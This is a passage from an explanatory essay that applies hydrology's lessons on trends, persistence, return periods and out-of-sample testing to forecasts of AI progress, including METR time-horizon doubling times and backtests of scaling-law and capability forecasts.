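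If the river is changing, the line avoids the bias in forecasts based on the mean. But the line has a smaller average squared error only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of the estimated slope. With 30 peaks, this means the true average has to rise by more than about 0.6 standard deviations over the record. If the trend is weaker than that, a hydrologist who ignores it will make better forecasts on average, even though the trend is real. The rule is the same however far ahead the forecast goes, because the error from ignoring the slope and the error from estimating it both grow in proportion to the distance.

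The true slope is unknown, so hydrologists need some other reason to believe in a trend. Slater and colleagues think nonstationary methods are valuable mainly when hydrologists have good grounds to suspect a physically plausible and predictable driver of change. A new reservoir is such a driver, because engineers know when it fills and how much water it can hold back. A 30-year rise with no known cause doesn't give hydrologists those grounds.

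### Wet years on the Colorado

The calculation above treated the years as independent, but rivers tend to have wet decades and dry decades. Hydrologists call this long-term persistence. If years are independent, the standard error of an n-year average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single year. With persistence, it is

σ / n^(1−H)

H is the Hurst coefficient, named after Harold Hurst, who found the pattern in long records of the Nile. It equals 0.5 for independent years and gets closer to 1 as wet and dry spells last longer. If H is 0.8, 20 years of data give about as good an estimate of the average as 3 independent years would, and 100 years about as good as 6. Matching 20 independent years would take about 1,800 years of data.

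Persistence also makes trends look more convincing than they are. In *Nature's style* (2005), Cohn and Lins ran trend tests on simulated records with long-term persistence. Tests that ignored the persistence greatly overstated the significance of the trends. Calvani and Perona simulate a river whose parameters never change. Its flow still shows a long trend that continues to the present, so an observer with only the recent record would conclude that the river had changed.

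The Colorado River Compact of 1922 is a well-known case of planners mistaking a wet spell for normal conditions. It divided 15 million acre-feet of water a year (18.5 cubic kilometres) between the states of the upper and lower basins. The negotiators had only about two decades of measurements, which suggested an average flow of about 16.4 million acre-feet a year. According to later tree-ring reconstructions, those decades were among the wettest in centuries. The average over the following century was a little under 15 million.

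The negotiators extended an average rather than a trend, but persistence affects both. The Colorado's yearly flow has a standard deviation of roughly 30 percent of its mean. If the years were independent, a 20-year average would have a standard error of about 7 percent, and a 10 percent overestimate would be fairly unusual. With H at 0.8, the standard error is about 16 percent, and an overestimate of that size is not unusual.

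The river's flows since 2000 also support Milly's side of the dispute. They have been well below the twentieth-century average, and climate scientists attribute part of the decline to warming. A planner who had learned from the compact to distrust every short-term change would have missed this real decline.

### Return periods when the odds drift

Suppose a flood has a 1 percent chance of occurring this year and that chance grows by 3 percent a year, to 1.03 percent next year and so on. The chance of avoiding the flood for 30 years is the product of the 30 yearly chances of avoiding it:

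(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.0103) × … = 0.62

The risk over 30 years is therefore 38 percent instead of 26. By the thirtieth year, the yearly chance has reached 2.4 percent, or 1 in 42.

"The 100-year flood" no longer has a single meaning here. One way to redefine the return period, which Calvani and Perona use, is as an expected waiting time, the average number of years until the flood occurs. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the yearly probabilities, it is

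T = 1 + (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

Some hydrologists define the return period as the average wait until the next flood of a given size. If the chance of that flood stays at 1 percent a year, the wait is 100 years. If the chance starts at 1 percent and is multiplied by 1.03 each year, the wait is about 39 years. Other hydrologists define the return period as the time in which they expect one such flood on average, which gives 47 years for the same growth. The two definitions agree only when the chance is constant.

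Expected waiting time also fails as a measure of risk when floods become rarer. If the yearly chance starts at 1 percent and shrinks by 3 percent a year, there is a 72 percent chance that the flood never occurs, so the average waiting time is infinite. An infinite average doesn't help someone building a dike, but the risk over the next 30 years is still well defined.

Rootzén and Katz avoided the difficulty in *Design Life Level* (2013) by starting from the structure's lifetime. The design life level is the flood size that has a stated chance of being exceeded at least once during a stated period, such as 2030 to 2059. On a Gumbel curve with a location of 100 and a scale of 30, the 100-year flood is 238, and a dike built for it has a 26 percent chance of being overtopped at least once in 30 years if the curve doesn't change. If the probabilities of all large floods instead grow by 3 percent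 a year, that risk rises by nearly half. Keeping it at 26 percent means building for a flood of 252, which is only 6 percent larger and has a first-year chance of about 1 in 159. With a heavier-tailed curve, the dike would have to be built for a flood more than 6 percent larger.

Drift isn't always worth modelling. Calvani and Perona work out how fast the parameters of a flood distribution can change before the ordinary return-period formula becomes misleading. Within those limits, the ordinary formula differed from the full calculation by no more than about 5 percent for the best parameters they tested.

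AI developers could adapt the design life level to rare failures by estimating the chance of at least one serious failure during the months a model will be in service. A rate of one failure in a million conversations describes one model and one pattern of use, and it changes if users learn which prompts cause failures or the model gains access to more tools. The chance of a failure over the whole service period is still well defined when the rate changes, but to calculate it, developers must state how they expect the rate to change.

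### How fast time horizons double

METR has published several estimates of the doubling time of AI time horizons, and they differ by much more than the about 10 percent that errors in human task times could explain. The latest estimate is from Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026.

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
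| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | latest estimate, with harder tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The three January figures come from the same release and differ mainly because the periods they cover start in different years. Slater and colleagues warn of the same problem in hydrology, where an apparent shift can depend on the start and end dates of the analysis. The shorter periods also contain fewer models. For the 131-day estimate, METR gives a 95 percent interval of 107 to 161 days, or between 5-fold and 11-fold growth a year.

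Changing the tasks doesn't explain the faster recent growth, because the doubling time also fell on METR's original suite, from 196 days over the whole record to 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't explain it either, because the leading models had passed it by early 2025.

It is less clear whether growth is still speeding up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Adding METR's latest figure, about 110 days, makes this look like steady acceleration. But in a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper was published. That is a doubling every three and a half months, almost the same as the November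 figure. On these numbers, growth sped up around 2024 or 2025 and has since stayed at roughly the new rate.

Nobody can check this by joining the old and new measurements, because they come from different sets of tasks. A rise from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November would be only a little more than one doubling in nine months, which would be a sharp slowdown.

The choice of growth rate has a modest effect on near-term forecasts. METR's original trend implied that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, they would reach it in September 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in June 2028 if it doubles every 7 months. A thousandfold increase would take three years at the faster rate and almost six at the slower one.

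### Four curves through the same points

Those dates assume a constant doubling time. Moss tested that assumption in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using a Bayesian model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. He modeled the growth of ability over time with four curves. A straight line means a constant doubling time, a quadratic means growth keeps accelerating, a power law can bend upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off.

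All four fitted METR's data about equally well, judged by their calibration and by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. But their forecasts for a 50 percent success rate were very different.

| Shape of growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
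| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

One forecasting group associates a horizon of 125 years with an AI that could take over all of an AI developer's coding. The straight line and the quadratic give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The intervals overlap only slightly, but each is too narrow because Moss treated the human task times as exact. They also leave out uncertainty about which curve is right.

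Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated date barely differed from the one he had assumed, so the data contained almost no information about it.

Kwa replied that METR has measurements going back to 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record well. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well. But the longer record has a visible kink that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. Moss thought two straight lines joined near the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, looked better than one, though he didn't fit them. A kink with a known cause resembles a change of control on a river, and suggests giving the older models less weight in a forecast.

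METR fits an exponential partly because it matched data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. METR rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences early in the curve lead to very different ceilings. The second reason means that the data can't locate a ceiling, not that there is none. If horizons followed a logistic curve and had reached a tenth of their maximum, they would be only 10 percent below a pure exponential. Nobody could detect that shortfall, because Kwa puts the usual error in a horizon at a factor of about 2 in each direction.

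The hydrologists' rule about trend lines also applies here. Adding an acceleration term to a constant growth rate improves the forecast only if the true acceleration is larger than the standard error of its estimate. The four shapes fit METR's data about equally well, so those data alone are a weak basis for adding the term, and the case for acceleration has to rest on something that would cause it.

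Kwa describes one argument of this kind. An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. If such an AI is ever built, horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential. This is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but we can't use it to predict when.

A small change in the rate of acceleration has a large effect. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took.

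| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 57 months |
| the same time | 36 months |
| 10% less than the last | 23 months |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. The AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding and research, has a parameter of this type called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". According to Kwa, changing it can move the arrival of the first automated coder to anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to set it with.

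### A lasting acceleration or a temporary boost

Reinforcement learning may have temporarily sped up the growth of horizons. After the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, developers rapidly increased the compute they used to train models on tasks with checkable answers. A developer that spends 1 percent of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold and raise its total compute by only half. Another fiftyfold increase would multiply the total by 17. If the faster growth of horizons came mainly from the early increases, it should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget.

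The gains across benchmarks are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It finds no clear acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems in a format that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a moderate change.

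Some evidence suggests that the boost did not come in one sudden jump. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring horizons of 8 hours by August 2025. But progress was only about 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

Even a temporary boost would leave a permanent gain. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years and then returned to doubling every seven months, they would stay about ten times as long as under the old trend and reach every later milestone two years earlier.

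The other candidate is AI's own contribution to AI research, which could last longer because better models can help build their successors faster. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the acceleration on Anthropic's AECI benchmark index as 1.9-fold, and reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of it but cited no decisive evidence.

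Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff saw the data, so their judgement is worth more than an outsider's guess, but outsiders can't test whether another interpretation fits equally well.

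Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could also be explained by a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, with no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) refitted the same chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before matched the points well. The fit is informal and uses few points, but it shows that part of the 1.9-fold figure could come from a jump.

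A jump and a steeper slope look much the same after a year but lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a company has made two years' worth of progress in one year. Three years from now, it will still be one year ahead of its old trend if the extra progress came from a jump, but four years ahead if its rate of progress doubled and stays doubled. Hydrologists can often identify jumps more easily, because a step change in a river's flow may have an obvious cause, such as a dam.

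The time horizons also don't clearly support the AECI result. If capability had been advancing twice as fast since October 2025, horizons might be expected to double about twice as fast as before, but METR's November estimate is close to the rate Kwa gave in January. The two measures cover different models, since only the AECI scores include unreleased ones. METR's new tasks are also harder, and an average over a longer period would dilute a recent change. The disagreement is still a reason not to use the doubled rate in a long forecast yet.

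AI progress probably has persistence too. Successful training methods spread to other developers and stay in use, so when one model is above the trend, the next ones tend to be as well. Six successive models above the old line are therefore much weaker evidence of a new growth rate than six independent observations would be. METR's intervals, which come from resampling tasks and attempts, don't account for this correlation between models.

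### Replacing the calendar with a driver

Time itself doesn't cause floods or AI progress. Hydrologists who know what is changing a river can let the flood distribution depend on that driver, such as air temperature or the area of paved ground, instead of on the year. AI forecasters can similarly relate the horizon H to training compute C:

log₂ H = a + b × log₂ C

The constant b is the number of times the horizon doubles each time compute doubles. If b is 1.5 and compute doubles every nine months, horizons double every six months. When compute growth slows, the forecast growth in horizons slows too, whereas a trend fitted to dates continues at the old rate.

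The method requires data on both quantities, which Costa had for only seven systems. Compute figures are missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in his sample, including every one released in 2026. The gaps depend on which developers disclose compute and when, so they aren't random. The seven systems also come from a narrow period, so a line fitted to them can't show whether the gains came from compute, better algorithms, more data or longer reasoning.

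Two quantities that both grow exponentially will lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes even if neither affects the other, so a good fit would not show that compute drives the trend. Slater and colleagues recall that the statistician Udny Yule warned about such "nonsense correlations" in 1926. To separate the effect of compute from that of other changes over time, forecasters need models released at the same time but trained with very different amounts of compute, or a period in which the growth rate of compute changed.

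Compute growth appears to have slowed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If horizons depended only on chip sales, with b constant, their doubling time should have almost doubled, but it fell. Chip sales are only a rough proxy for the compute used to train any one model, and new chips take time to affect new models. Still, the mismatch suggests that something besides the supply of chips has become more important.

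A forecaster who uses a driver also has to forecast the driver. Future chip sales depend on investment, factory capacity and electricity, and forecasting those sales is another extrapolation. But forecasters can find evidence about the limits on these quantities, which they can't do for the doubling time itself. Chip factories take years to build, for example, so construction already under way tells forecasters something about supply in 2029.

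Faster research can at least partly offset slower chip growth. If half of past progress came from more compute and half from better methods, and compute growth has slowed as much as chip sales have, methods would have to improve about 1.5 times as fast as before to keep the overall rate of progress constant. The even split is an assumption, and the two sources of progress aren't independent. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow research even if AI did all the intellectual work. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

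Opposing changes can also make a river's record look stationary. If storms become heavier while engineers build reservoirs upstream, the annual peaks may show no trend until a flood is large enough to fill the reservoirs. A steady doubling time for AI could similarly result from faster research offsetting slower chip growth, and it would change as soon as either did.

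## Testing an extrapolation against results it was not fitted to

Moss's four growth curves all fitted METR's data about equally well, so the data could not distinguish between them. Forecasters can wait for new results, or they can set aside some existing results, fit each curve to the rest, and check which one comes closest to the results they set aside. Hydrologists have used this second approach for decades. The test is informative only if the results set aside differ from the fitted ones in roughly the way future results will.

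### Klemeš's four tests

A rainfall-runoff model calculates a river's flow from the weather over its catchment, the land that drains into the river. Hydrologists calibrate most of these models by fitting their constants to past flows. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, Klemeš (1986) proposed that a model's test should be as hard as the task the model will be used for. *RAT* (Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues, 2021) lists the four levels of his testing scheme.

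| Test | Fitted to | Judged on |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One period | Another period on the same river |
| Proxy-basin | One river | A neighbouring river |
| Differential split-sample | For example, wet years | Dry years on the same river |
| Proxy-basin differential | Wet years on one river | Dry years on a neighbouring river |

The differential test suits forecasts for a changing climate because it evaluates the model under conditions unlike those it was fitted to. Klemeš called the power of his tests "rather modest" and considered passing them necessary but not sufficient.

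More than twenty years later, hydrologists still routinely used only the first test, according to Andréassian, Perrin and colleagues (2009), in *Crash tests for a standardized evaluation of hydrological models*. They suspected that the others were too discouraging, and showed what happened when one model took all four on 600 French catchments. The score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

efficiency = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean flow)

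A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than always predicting the mean scores 0.

| Test | Median catchment | Catchment a quarter of the way up from the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Differential split-sample | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Proxy-basin | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Proxy-basin differential | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The model performed about as well in a different climate, but not on a different river. This is weak evidence that climate change won't make the model much less accurate. Nicolle and colleagues warn that a differential test can only use the contrasts in the record, which may be far smaller than future changes.

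In AI, the nearest equivalent of a neighbouring river is another developer's model family, so a scaling law tested only on its own developer's runs has not yet been through a proxy-basin test. Hu and colleagues found errors about four times as high when they used their curves to predict benchmark scores from loss in unfamiliar model families.

### Why random hold-out is too easy

In machine learning, researchers often test a model by hiding a random tenth of the data. That works well if the model will be used on more data of the same kind. The test is far too easy for an extrapolation, because almost every hidden point lies between points the model was fitted to.

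Suppose a forecaster fits a straight line, on logarithmic axes, to many training runs spread evenly over a thousandfold range of compute. Random noise in n runs makes the line uncertain, with a squared standard error of

(σ²/n) × (1 + 12u²)

where σ is the size of the noise and u is the distance from the middle of the range, measured in widths of the range. Averaged over the range, the bracket equals 2. At a thousand times the compute of the largest run, u is 1.5 and the bracket equals 28, so the standard error is √14, or 3.7, times as large.

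The error from using the wrong formula grows much faster. If the true relation is a gentle parabola, the best straight line is only slightly off inside the range but far off outside it. The table gives both errors relative to their typical size inside the range.

| Position of the hidden run | Error from noise | Error from a slight bend |
|---|---|---|
| Random, inside the range | 1 | 1 |
| 32 times the largest fitted run | 2.5 | 12 |
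| 1,000 times the largest fitted run | 3.7 | 29 |

A bend that causes a 0.1 percent error in a random hold-out would therefore cause an error of about 3 percent at a thousand times the compute. In the earlier example, a 2 percent difference in loss changed the benchmark score by 28 points.

Random hold-out can also put nearly identical results in both the fitting data and the test data. If a hydrologist holds out random days, the days before and after a held-out flood peak usually remain in the fitting data. The same happens if an AI forecaster holds out one measurement from a training run and keeps the next one.

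### Wet decades and dry decades in Australia

Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, measured how a model's error grows as test conditions differ more from those it was fitted to. They calibrated three rainfall-runoff models on every ten-year window in the records of 216 catchments in southeast Australia. Most of the records covered 1974 to 2006. They then tested each calibrated model on every window that didn't overlap its calibration window, which gave up to 156 tests per catchment.

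Some decades are harder to model than others, so they didn't compare raw errors. They compared each error with the one the model made when calibrated on the test decade itself:

loss of robustness = (error with constants from another decade) / (error with constants from the test decade) − 1

The loss was typically 18 to 20 percent when the two decades were about equally wet. When the calibration decade was 15 percent wetter than the test decade, the loss rose to about 30 percent for two of the models and 40 percent for the third. Models calibrated in wetter decades overestimated the flow in drier ones. The loss was smaller when models were calibrated in drier decades and tested in wetter ones.

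AI forecasters could use the same ratio. Fitting a scaling law to all the runs, including the large ones, shows how closely the formula can match them. Any extra error when the large runs are left out of the fit comes from extrapolating.

The 156 tests are not independent, because a 33-year record contains only three separate decades. A failed test can also have more than one cause. Fowler and colleagues, in a 2018 study cited by Nicolle and colleagues, found it difficult to tell whether a model had failed a differential test because of its structure or its calibration. Similarly, the first Chinchilla fit had a serviceable formula, but its optimizer had stopped too early.

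Nicolle and colleagues propose a check that needs only one calibration. They compute the model's bias in each year and see whether it rises or falls with temperature or rainfall. On 21 French catchments, the trends closely matched those from the full set of split-sample tests. The check needs at least 20 years of data, so that no single year has much influence on the fit. A scaling law fitted to ten runs doesn't meet that condition, because the largest run shifts the curve towards its own result, which makes the error at that run look too small.

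### Floods withheld from a neural network

Neural networks now give some of the most accurate predictions of river flow, but many hydrologists have doubted that they can predict floods larger than those in their training data. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested this on 498 US catchments in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They trained a network only on years whose highest flow had a return period of five years or less, then tested it on years with larger floods. Because the network uses a full year of weather for each prediction, they also removed the year before each large flood from the training data.

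They compared it with a version that had to conserve water, with the Sacramento model, an older type with a few adjustable constants, and with the US National Water Model, which simulates physical processes. The bias columns show how far off each model was for the highest 2 percent of flows.

| Model | Efficiency, large-flood years | High-flow bias, ordinary test | High-flow bias, large-flood years |
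|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.81 | −7% | −17% |
| Network that conserves water | 0.77 | −13% | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.66 | −16% | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.67 | −13% | −20% |

The network did best overall, and adding a law of physics made it worse. But every model underestimated high flows, and the underestimate was larger in years with large floods. The National Water Model is a useful control because its calibration was the same in both tests. Its underestimate still grew by 7 points, and the network's grew by 10. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from large floods being harder to predict, not from their absence in training. Frame and colleagues caution that this bias measure is volatile.

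The extrapolation also did not reach as far as it sounds. About 78 percent of the test years had floods with return periods between 5 and 25 years, and only 84 of roughly 1,600 exceeded 100 years. The withheld floods were extreme for their own catchments, but the network was trained on all 498 catchments together. A 50-year flood on a dry river may be smaller, per square kilometre, than an ordinary flood on a wet river, so the training data may have included similar floods.

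### A ceiling on the largest flood

Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, object that nobody would leave known extremes out of a working model. They trained five networks of the same type on 196 Swiss catchments, keeping every flood in the training data, then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with more extreme storms, which Swiss meteorologists estimate occur once in 50, 100 or 300 years.

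The networks could not predict a flow above 73 millimetres a day, measured as a depth of water over the whole catchment, even though the training data contained a flood of 183 millimetres a day. A network's output is a constant plus a weighted sum of 64 internal signals, each between −1 and 1, so it can't exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values, however much it rains. In practice, predictions stopped at 60 millimetres a day, even with 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days, partly because the network's internal gates kept much of the extra rain from affecting its memory.

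Baste and colleagues compared the plain networks with a hybrid, in which a network sets the constants of a conventional rainfall-runoff model. In the three catchments with the highest flows, the 300-year storm had 39 percent more rain than the 50-year storm. The plain networks predicted a peak flow 6 percent higher for the larger storm, and the hybrid predicted one 51 percent higher. Nobody has observed the true response to these storms, but hydrologists expect flow to rise faster than rain once the ground is saturated.

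An ordinary split-sample test would have favoured the wrong model for this job. On later years from the same catchments, the plain networks had a median efficiency of 0.84 and the hybrid 0.79. The plain networks were also more accurate on the 201 wet days before the rain was changed. Only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01 percent, had flows above the ceiling, so a network could fit them poorly with almost no effect on its average score.

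Enlarging the network to 256 internal signals and adding American catchments to its training data raised the highest flow it produced to 110 millimetres a day. That was still well below the largest flood in the expanded training data, which reached 299 millimetres a day.

Researchers can use simulations to test predictions of floods larger than any observed. *Interpolation vs. Extrapolation in Flood Forecasting* (Mantilla, Barco and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a detailed physical model stands in for the real river. Researchers feed it artificial storms, train simpler models on part of the resulting record, and compare their predictions with larger floods from the same simulation. Mlodozeniec and Frei did this type of test with their ten artificial training runs. Such tests can expose a bad method, but passing one only shows that a method works in the simulation.

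### A procedure for AI forecasts

Several of these lessons carry over to a backtest, which is a forecast of results that have already happened, made without using them.

1. Order the training runs by compute, or the models by release date, and choose a cutoff.
2. Hide everything beyond the cutoff, and choose the formula and the runs to exclude without looking at it.
3. Refit the curve from scratch, and record a forecast and an interval for each hidden result.
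4. Make a simple rival forecast, such as no change or a continuation of the old trend.
5. Score both forecasts.
6. Move the cutoff further back, repeat, and plot the error against the extrapolation distance.

The second step is the hardest to do honestly, because anyone who works in the field already knows how the last few years turned out. A forecaster who backtests a broken power law today may have chosen it because they knew the held-out data contained a break. Registering a forecast before the training run starts, as Marin did, removes that problem.

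Forecasters can score an interval by its width plus a penalty for missing. If the interval is meant to contain the result with probability 1 − α, a standard rule is

score = width + (2/α) × (distance by which the result falls outside)

A lower score is better. A very wide interval scores badly even if it contains the result, and a narrow one scores badly if it misses. Counting how many intervals contain the result is not very informative when there are only a handful of intervals.

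The rival forecast matters because errors look small as percentages of the loss. In the earlier two-curve example, the largest run had a loss of 2.226, and one of the curves gave 1.951 at a thousand times the compute. If that curve were right, a forecast of no improvement would be only 14 percent too high. An error of 1 percent of the loss is about 7 percent of the improvement, which is a more informative figure.

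Testing a long extrapolation leaves few runs for the fit. If a developer's runs range from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ operations, a backtest that extrapolates by a factor of 1,000 can be fitted only to the runs up to 10¹⁸. With so few runs, the backtest will tend to exaggerate the error from noise. But it can't include a break in the trend beyond 10²¹, so it may still understate the error of the real forecast.

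### The record for loss and benchmark scores

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's researchers fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of its partial results, and it was very accurate. OpenAI did not publish the compute figures or the fitted constants, so outsiders can't calculate the error.

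OpenAI also registered forecasts of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most forecasts were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a past bet was wise, larger models had done worse than smaller ones before GPT-4. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

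In most later tests, the extrapolations were close to the results. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step forecast, from compute to loss on the correct answers and from that loss to accuracy on ARC Challenge. The runs behind the first step used up to 10²² operations, and the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10²⁵. The forecast was only slightly too low, though the second step also drew on Meta's larger Llama 2 models. Marin's forecast and the particle-physics ones described earlier were within 1 percent. Caballero and colleagues withheld points from the fit in every chart they published, and report an accurate extrapolation to ten times the scale in several quantities at once.

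This record is good, but it probably makes the method look better than it is, because developers choose which forecasts to publish and have little reason to advertise one that failed. In most of these cases, the same team also trained both the small and the large models in a consistent way, so the cases are closer to split-sample tests than to proxy-basin tests.

Forecasts of the scores AI models would reach by a given date have done worse. In 2021, forecasters recruited by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022. It reached 50.3 percent. On MMLU, they forecast 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. These forecasters had to guess what developers would build and when, whereas OpenAI already knew the size of its next model.

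### The time-horizon trend since March 2025

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025, so results from any later model can be used to test it. The fairest test uses models that METR measured on the original tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 56 minutes on those tasks. The table projects that figure forward, doubling it every seven months.

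| Model | Released | Forecast | Measured | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 min | 94 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95 min | 138 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 136 min | 289 min | 2.1 |

All three forecasts were too low, the last by the most. But all three start from METR's estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, so if that estimate was too low, it alone would make the forecasts too low. The gap for Opus 4.5 is also about as large as the usual error in a single horizon estimate. The evidence that growth had sped up was fairly good by the end of 2025, but not conclusive.

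By November 2026 the forecasts differed much more. From one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 7 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 47. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, which corresponds to a doubling every 4.2 months.

That result comes from new tasks, so comparing it with the forecasts requires knowing how the new tasks relate to the old ones. Most of the old tasks took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they could not have distinguished 27 hours from 47.

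Without published horizons for the same models on both task sets, the best available check is to calculate how large a mismatch between the sets would change the conclusion. The seven-month trend could be right only if a model's horizon were 3.7 times as long on the new tasks as on the old ones. When METR changed its suite in January, the largest increase among the models listed earlier was 55 percent, for GPT-5. The seven-month forecast was therefore almost certainly too low.

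The 3.6-month doubling time would match the results if the new tasks shortened horizons by a factor of 1.7. The data don't rule this out, since the horizon of one of the GPT-4 models fell by more than that in January. But METR estimated the 3.6-month figure in November 2026, after seeing the results, so it was not a forecast from March 2025. Extending it backwards from 27 hours gives a horizon of about 34 minutes in March 2025 instead of an hour, so either the new tasks give older models shorter horizons or the growth rate was not constant.

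Some expectations were too high. The 8-hour horizon mentioned earlier as a possibility for August 2025 was more than three times GPT-5's.

### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The longest at the time was about 5 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. She put a 20 percent chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance on more than about 40.

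Seven weeks later she called this much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and she now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress.

So far, her first forecast looks better than her correction. METR reported 27 hours in November, close to her original median. Her range of 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 doublings wide, and because the result falls inside it, the range's score is also 1.4. A result of 60 hours would have been 0.6 doublings above the range. With α at 0.4, the penalty would have been five times that distance, bringing the total score to 4.3. To reach 100 hours by New Year, horizons would have to double almost twice in about six weeks.

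Cotra's forecasts can't be judged conclusively either, because they concerned software tasks like those in the old suite, and the tasks have changed. She expected METR to have trouble creating enough similar tasks to measure horizons through the end of the year. Her revised forecast could still be right if models that manage 27 hours on the new tasks would manage nearly four times as much on tasks like the old ones. Horizons clearly depend on the type of task. In March, she thought agents already exceeded 100 hours on some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, and she excluded those from her forecast.

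The starting value may explain much of the difference. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 6.2-fold between early February and late November. A 12-hour horizon would grow to 75 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, with private tasks and the correction for noisy task lengths, is 5 hours 20 minutes, which would grow to 33 hours.

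## Deciding how far to extend a curve and what margin to add

A backtest shows how quickly a curve's errors have grown with distance from the data. Someone still has to decide how far to extend the curve and how much margin to add to its estimate before building a dike or releasing a model. Hydrologists have written rules for both decisions, some based on physics and others on little more than habit.

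### Limits on extending a rating curve

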